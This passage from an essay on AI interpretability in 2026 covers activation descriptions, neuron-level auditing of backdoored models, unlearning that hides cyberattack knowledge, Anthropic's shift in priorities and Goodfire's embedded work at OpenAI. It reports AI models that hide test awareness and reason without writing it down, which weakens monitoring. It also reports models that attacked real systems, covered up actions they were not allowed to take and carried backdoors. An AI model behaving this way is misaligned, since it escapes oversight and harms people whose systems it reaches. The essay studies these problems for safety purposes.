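as small as possible. An SAE also has to reconstruct activity, but here the sentences take the place of the feature dictionary, so nobody has to choose its size or label its entries.

Agents with this tool did better on an auditing benchmark than agents with the alternatives. They could also succeed without seeing the flawed model's training data, which removes the main doubt about the 2025 experiment. Anthropic also used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not mention this.

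The descriptions can still be wrong. Training rewards text that helps the second copy rebuild the activity, but does not directly reward text that is true or easy to understand. A description could contain an invented detail that the second copy ignores, and a reader would have no way to tell. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with independent methods, and a safety team would need to do the same before acting on a description.

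Shone and Dunlap audited models in another way, by comparing each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron before retraining. Some of their models had backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how a model behaves. Others had become broadly harmful after narrow training, or had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs. In each case, they looked for the neurons behind the new behaviour, and neurons helped an auditor find that behaviour. They also found that retraining tends to reuse functions the neurons already had. If this holds for larger models, much of an old map should remain accurate after further training.

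The most useful result concerns "unlearning", a safeguard that developers already rely on, which is meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap looked inside public models that had been put through unlearning for knowledge about cyberattacks. They concluded that most of the methods they tested hide the knowledge instead of removing it, through something resembling a backdoor. This is worrying because a developer who ran only an ordinary test would see the model answer badly and might take this as proof that the knowledge was gone.

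In most of these audits, researchers planted the behaviours to be found. A planted behaviour usually comes from brief training on one theme, so it may be easier to find than one that develops gradually.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026 Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted away from its long-term goal of decomposing models into components and describing how those components interact. The team now focuses on research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities include monitoring models for unstated misaligned intentions and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

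The reasons are mostly about what has changed in the models:

- Models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to catch problems. Lindsey says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and cites a similar finding by OpenAI about GPT-6 Astra.
- Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Developers need to find out why, and explain it to the public.
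- Alignment training "often generalizes poorly". It can change a model's behaviour in the situations used for training while leaving it much the same elsewhere, and developers want to predict when this will happen.

The team still does basic research, but it now studies how models think and how training generalises more often than it lists models' parts. It also studies models at several levels of abstraction. One of its newer tools is the J++ lens, which Anthropic described in October. It sorts a model's activity into clusters and mostly ignores those that give noisy readings, so it reveals the intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably than the earlier J-lens.

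The team's update doesn't say that mapping failed, and urgent problems would be a good reason to change priorities even if the maps were going well. But a successful map should be most useful in an emergency, so the team's turn to other work when one came counts against full decomposition. Nanda similarly says that years of work towards near-complete understanding contributed essentially nothing when researchers stopped Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognising tests.

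However, Anthropic's team kept working with features during 2026. In May it reported that a feature's connections to later parts of the model help predict whether changing the feature will steer the model's behaviour, and in June it was still developing new kinds of SAE. Years of studying directions in a model's activity may also have helped researchers find simple methods sooner.

The next 18 months should make this clearer. If the team's investigations regularly start from a feature or neuron already in a catalogue, the maps will have been worth making even though nobody finished them. If investigators mostly use probes, lenses and written descriptions produced on the spot, the case for large catalogues will be much weaker. The best evidence would be real investigations done both with and without a catalogue, by people who don't know the answer. The window runs from June 2027 to June 2028,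 so it also covers Amodei's deadline and much of the year for which Ho predicted fully decoded networks.

The Human Brain Project (HBP) also replaced a very ambitious goal with more practical ones, but its change had little else in common with Anthropic's. Outside critics and a formal mediation forced the HBP to change after it had driven away some of its own laboratories, whereas Anthropic's team announced its new direction itself. The HBP lacked most of the measurements it needed, while Anthropic has always had every weight and activation in its models. The HBP turned to general infrastructure for other scientists, and Anthropic turned to specific problems of its own. The HBP also spent public money and had to answer to outside assessors. Anthropic's account of its change comes from the team that made it, so outsiders have less evidence for judging whether the old programme was failing.

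### Goodfire's bet

Goodfire is betting that the problem was the choice of unit, and that models are readable enough to study in full. Cammarata proposes that researchers go back to studying a network's own neurons and circuits, with AI agents running more experiments than people could. Cammarata reports similar results in models with trillions of parameters. The essay also describes a redesign of the old image model InceptionV1 that kept its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were in the new version. If something similar works for language models, developers could make their models easier to map instead of waiting for better mapping tools.

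Investors valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion in February 2026. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI's leaders talked to Goodfire several times as OpenAI staff tried to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches that summer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says Goodfire reportedly turned down the acquisition because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. The $5 billion-plus price shows that OpenAI badly wanted better explanations, but it is weak evidence that Goodfire can supply them.

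The two companies agreed on a smaller arrangement. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside groups that would work inside the company. Goodfire's researchers will use their own software to examine models' internals, aiming to monitor and debug training runs and improve alignment. Anthropic's team now does similar work. The companies disagree about how readable a whole model is, but both are applying interpretability to problems developers have today.

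Transluce is another of the assessors. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and attempts to cheat the scoring. This work has little to do with neuron maps. Even an organisation that can map neurons may find it most useful to check how a model behaves.

Goodfire's work at OpenAI could become the best test yet of its approach, because a training run produces real problems that nobody planted. If Goodfire finds problems that OpenAI's other monitors missed, and OpenAI can confirm and fix them, that will be much stronger evidence than any description score. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, though, and its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire has promised to publish what it learns, but both companies have commercial reasons to talk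 more about the successes.
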